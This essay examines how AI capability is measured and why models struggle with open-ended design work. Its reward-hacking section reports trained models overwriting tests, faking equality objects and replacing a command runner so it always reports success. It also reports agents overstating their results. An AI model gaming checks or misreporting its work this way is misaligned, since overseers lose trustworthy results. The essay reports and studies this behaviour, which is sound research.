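METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by models' time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model many tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its success rate, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week.

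Those figures come from tidy tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an earlier set of tasks as self-contained, well specified and scorable by a program. The human times come from people new to the project, not from its regular staff. METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Part of that drop probably reflects a stricter standard, since a reviewer can reject working code for design flaws that no test covers, such as a confusing structure.

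METR (2026) found the same divide in its summary of what agents had done inside AI companies. Where progress was easy to verify, agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as reimplementing existing software (as in the Bun project). They were significantly weaker where the work required strategic judgement.

Kinniment and colleagues therefore added some tasks that no program could score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. This is fairly close to software design, because the designer has to decide what to measure and foresee how the result might mislead. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones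 such as Claude Opus 5.5.

It is hard to say how fast this improvement is. Faisal points out that METR has only a few such tasks and that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

Faisal also describes a comparison by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published about real work. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from METR's trend were roughly five hours and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times higher. Missing scores can't explain all of that difference, because real tasks also depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with the codebase, which METR's tasks deliberately leave out.

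The gap looks smaller in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group, gave models work that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it expects of people. The two leading models earned an average of 65% of the available marks, though a research plan with two-thirds of the marks may still be unusable. In an earlier, smaller trial by one of Epoch's researchers, the model failed every task.

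### Having an idea and judging it

Some work can be scored at the end but offers little guidance along the way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a new method of training AI. Their results were compared with those of a method that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time to test whether an idea worked. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' reports overstated their results.

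These agents could find out how well they were doing and still didn't produce a good idea, which counts against the view that models fail at open-ended work only because they lack that feedback. But the comparison is harsh, because the human method worked well enough to publish, and the many human ideas that failed in the same period are left out. A typical researcher given one attempt might not reach 15% either. The test also used only one human method, so it is weak evidence for any general conclusion.

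In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers read the results and rejected both.

By contrast, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found in *TasteVal* that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as experts on eight open-ended research tasks, and this efficiency had been doubling about every three months. They compared the model with the best attempt at each task by any of 24 experts. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent carried them out.

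Choosing an experiment takes judgement, and no unit test can check whether the choice was wise. So a model can evidently exercise some judgement of its own. The three studies may disagree less than they appear to, because in *TasteVal* the researchers had already chosen the tasks, whereas Owen and Bye's agents had to come up with something worth testing. Software design involves both kinds of work. An engineer who suspects that a database is too slow has to choose what to measure, which resembles Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks. Realising that the hospital doesn't need the database at all is more like what Owen and Bye's agents had to do.

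### Passing the tests without doing the job

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The simplest case in programming is a function that should sort any list but only stores the sorted versions of the lists in its tests. If a model can actually solve a hard task in one attempt out of 50, while some trick passes every time, the trick will earn 50 times as much reward per attempt, and reinforcement will make it more common.

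Alex Turner separates two things called reward hacking. A model may find an unintended solution to its task, as with the fake sorting function. Or it may pursue the reward itself, and would choose a higher score over finishing the task. Turner thinks nearly everything researchers have observed is of the first kind. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function, Claude did so in only eight of 33,000 trials.

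A model that has learned some tricks should use them where they fit, mostly on tasks like those it trained on, while a model that pursues reward should do so wherever reward is available, including where the old tricks don't work.

In a July 2026 experiment, researchers trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, by reinforcement on a wide range of coding tasks with exploitable tests, without telling them about the exploits. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. The models overwrote tests, copied out expected answers and created objects that count as equal to anything. In one group of tasks, the model couldn't overwrite the tests, and the researchers expected that evading them would take real reasoning. GPT-OSS instead replaced the program that ran its commands with one that always reported success.

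The habit of cheating spread to new tasks, but not very far. The trained models tried to cheat much more often than before, and they sometimes found exploits the researchers hadn't expected. On one task, which offered a chance to grab extra processors, a model did the long calculations in advance and reused the answers. On other tasks it tried the first exploit it thought of and then stopped. In one maze task, a file available to the model showed how the scoring worked. The model exploited the scoring when it found the file, but it seldom looked for it. Tests for wider misbehaviour, such as sabotage or helping people with bad intentions, showed practically no change.

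The researchers' best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, rather than a general drive for reward. This roughly matches what the experiments on combining skills suggest. Training with reward produced methods that carried over to similar tasks, and occasionally a new method, but not the persistence to investigate an unfamiliar situation. The researchers add that longer training might have changed this result, and that nearly all their tasks involved software.

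Cheating of this kind shows that rewarding a model for passing tests doesn't reliably teach it to serve the tests' purpose, but the model may still recognise that purpose. A model that writes "let's cheat" before it replaces a command seems to distinguish what the tests check from what they are for, although the phrase could be little more than a habit of speech, and Kimi never used it. If the model can tell the difference, its training didn't give it a reason to act on it.

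### Missing rewards or a missing ability

One of the two main explanations of why models do worse at design work is that they have had little reward for it. Epoch AI found that progress on measures mostly from mathematics and programming sped up at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It points out that such tasks are natural targets for reinforcement, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to verify. If this explanation is right, models would soon become good at design once there was a good way to score it.

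The other explanation is that models know many patterns and can test what they build, but can't yet reason from what the software is for to what it must do. If so, better scoring would raise their scores more than it would improve their designs.

Rewarding maintainability seems possible in principle, because a trainer could have agents make a series of later changes to a program and count how many succeed. If a good structure raised the chance of success for each change from 80% to 90%, it would take roughly 100 changes to each of two programs to tell the better structure from the worse with reasonable confidence. Agents could do this, though it would be far slower than running a set of tests. The score would favour designs that suit the changes the trainer thought of, so somebody would still have to predict what users will want.

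A trainer can also use a language model as the judge, as Kimi K2.5's developers did for qualities such as helpfulness. But judging design takes the same skill that models may lack, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people when Kinniment and colleagues had them score philosophical arguments. Systems in which a model proposes programs and another program scores them have worked so well partly because the scorer was much easier to write than the solution, which may not be true for design.

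The evidence so far weakly supports the first explanation, missing rewards. Within a year, models have moved from clearly below METR's bar to around it. Sumner's agents stopped writing empty functions after one change to the reviewers' instructions, which suggests that they could recognise a pointless solution once told to look for it. But Owen and Bye's agents fell far short even though they had a score. A defender of the first explanation can answer that having a score during the work isn't the same as having trained on thousands of similar tasks. Each attempt at inventing a training method is so expensive that models have probably received few rewards for it.

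Both explanations predict poor design from today's models, so distinguishing between them requires changing the training. If models design poorly because they lack rewards for good design, then training them on scored design projects should also raise the marks that independent engineers give to their new projects. If they lack the ability, their training scores should rise while the engineers see little improvement. But a bad scoring method would also produce that second result, so it would be ambiguous.

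A cleaner experiment would use requirements that follow from a program's purpose but don't appear in the request. A hospital might ask for a system to schedule operations without mentioning that one surgeon can't be in two theatres at once. Hidden tests could check for this, and another version of the request could state it outright. A model that does well only when the rule is stated can implement it but doesn't derive it from the program's purpose. Trainers could then reward a model for meeting unstated requirements in programs for hospitals, shops and libraries, and test it on one for an airport. Success there would mean that reward can teach a model to work from purposes. If the model learned what requests in the training fields usually leave out but still assigned one aircraft to two gates at the same time, that would be good evidence that it lacks this ability.
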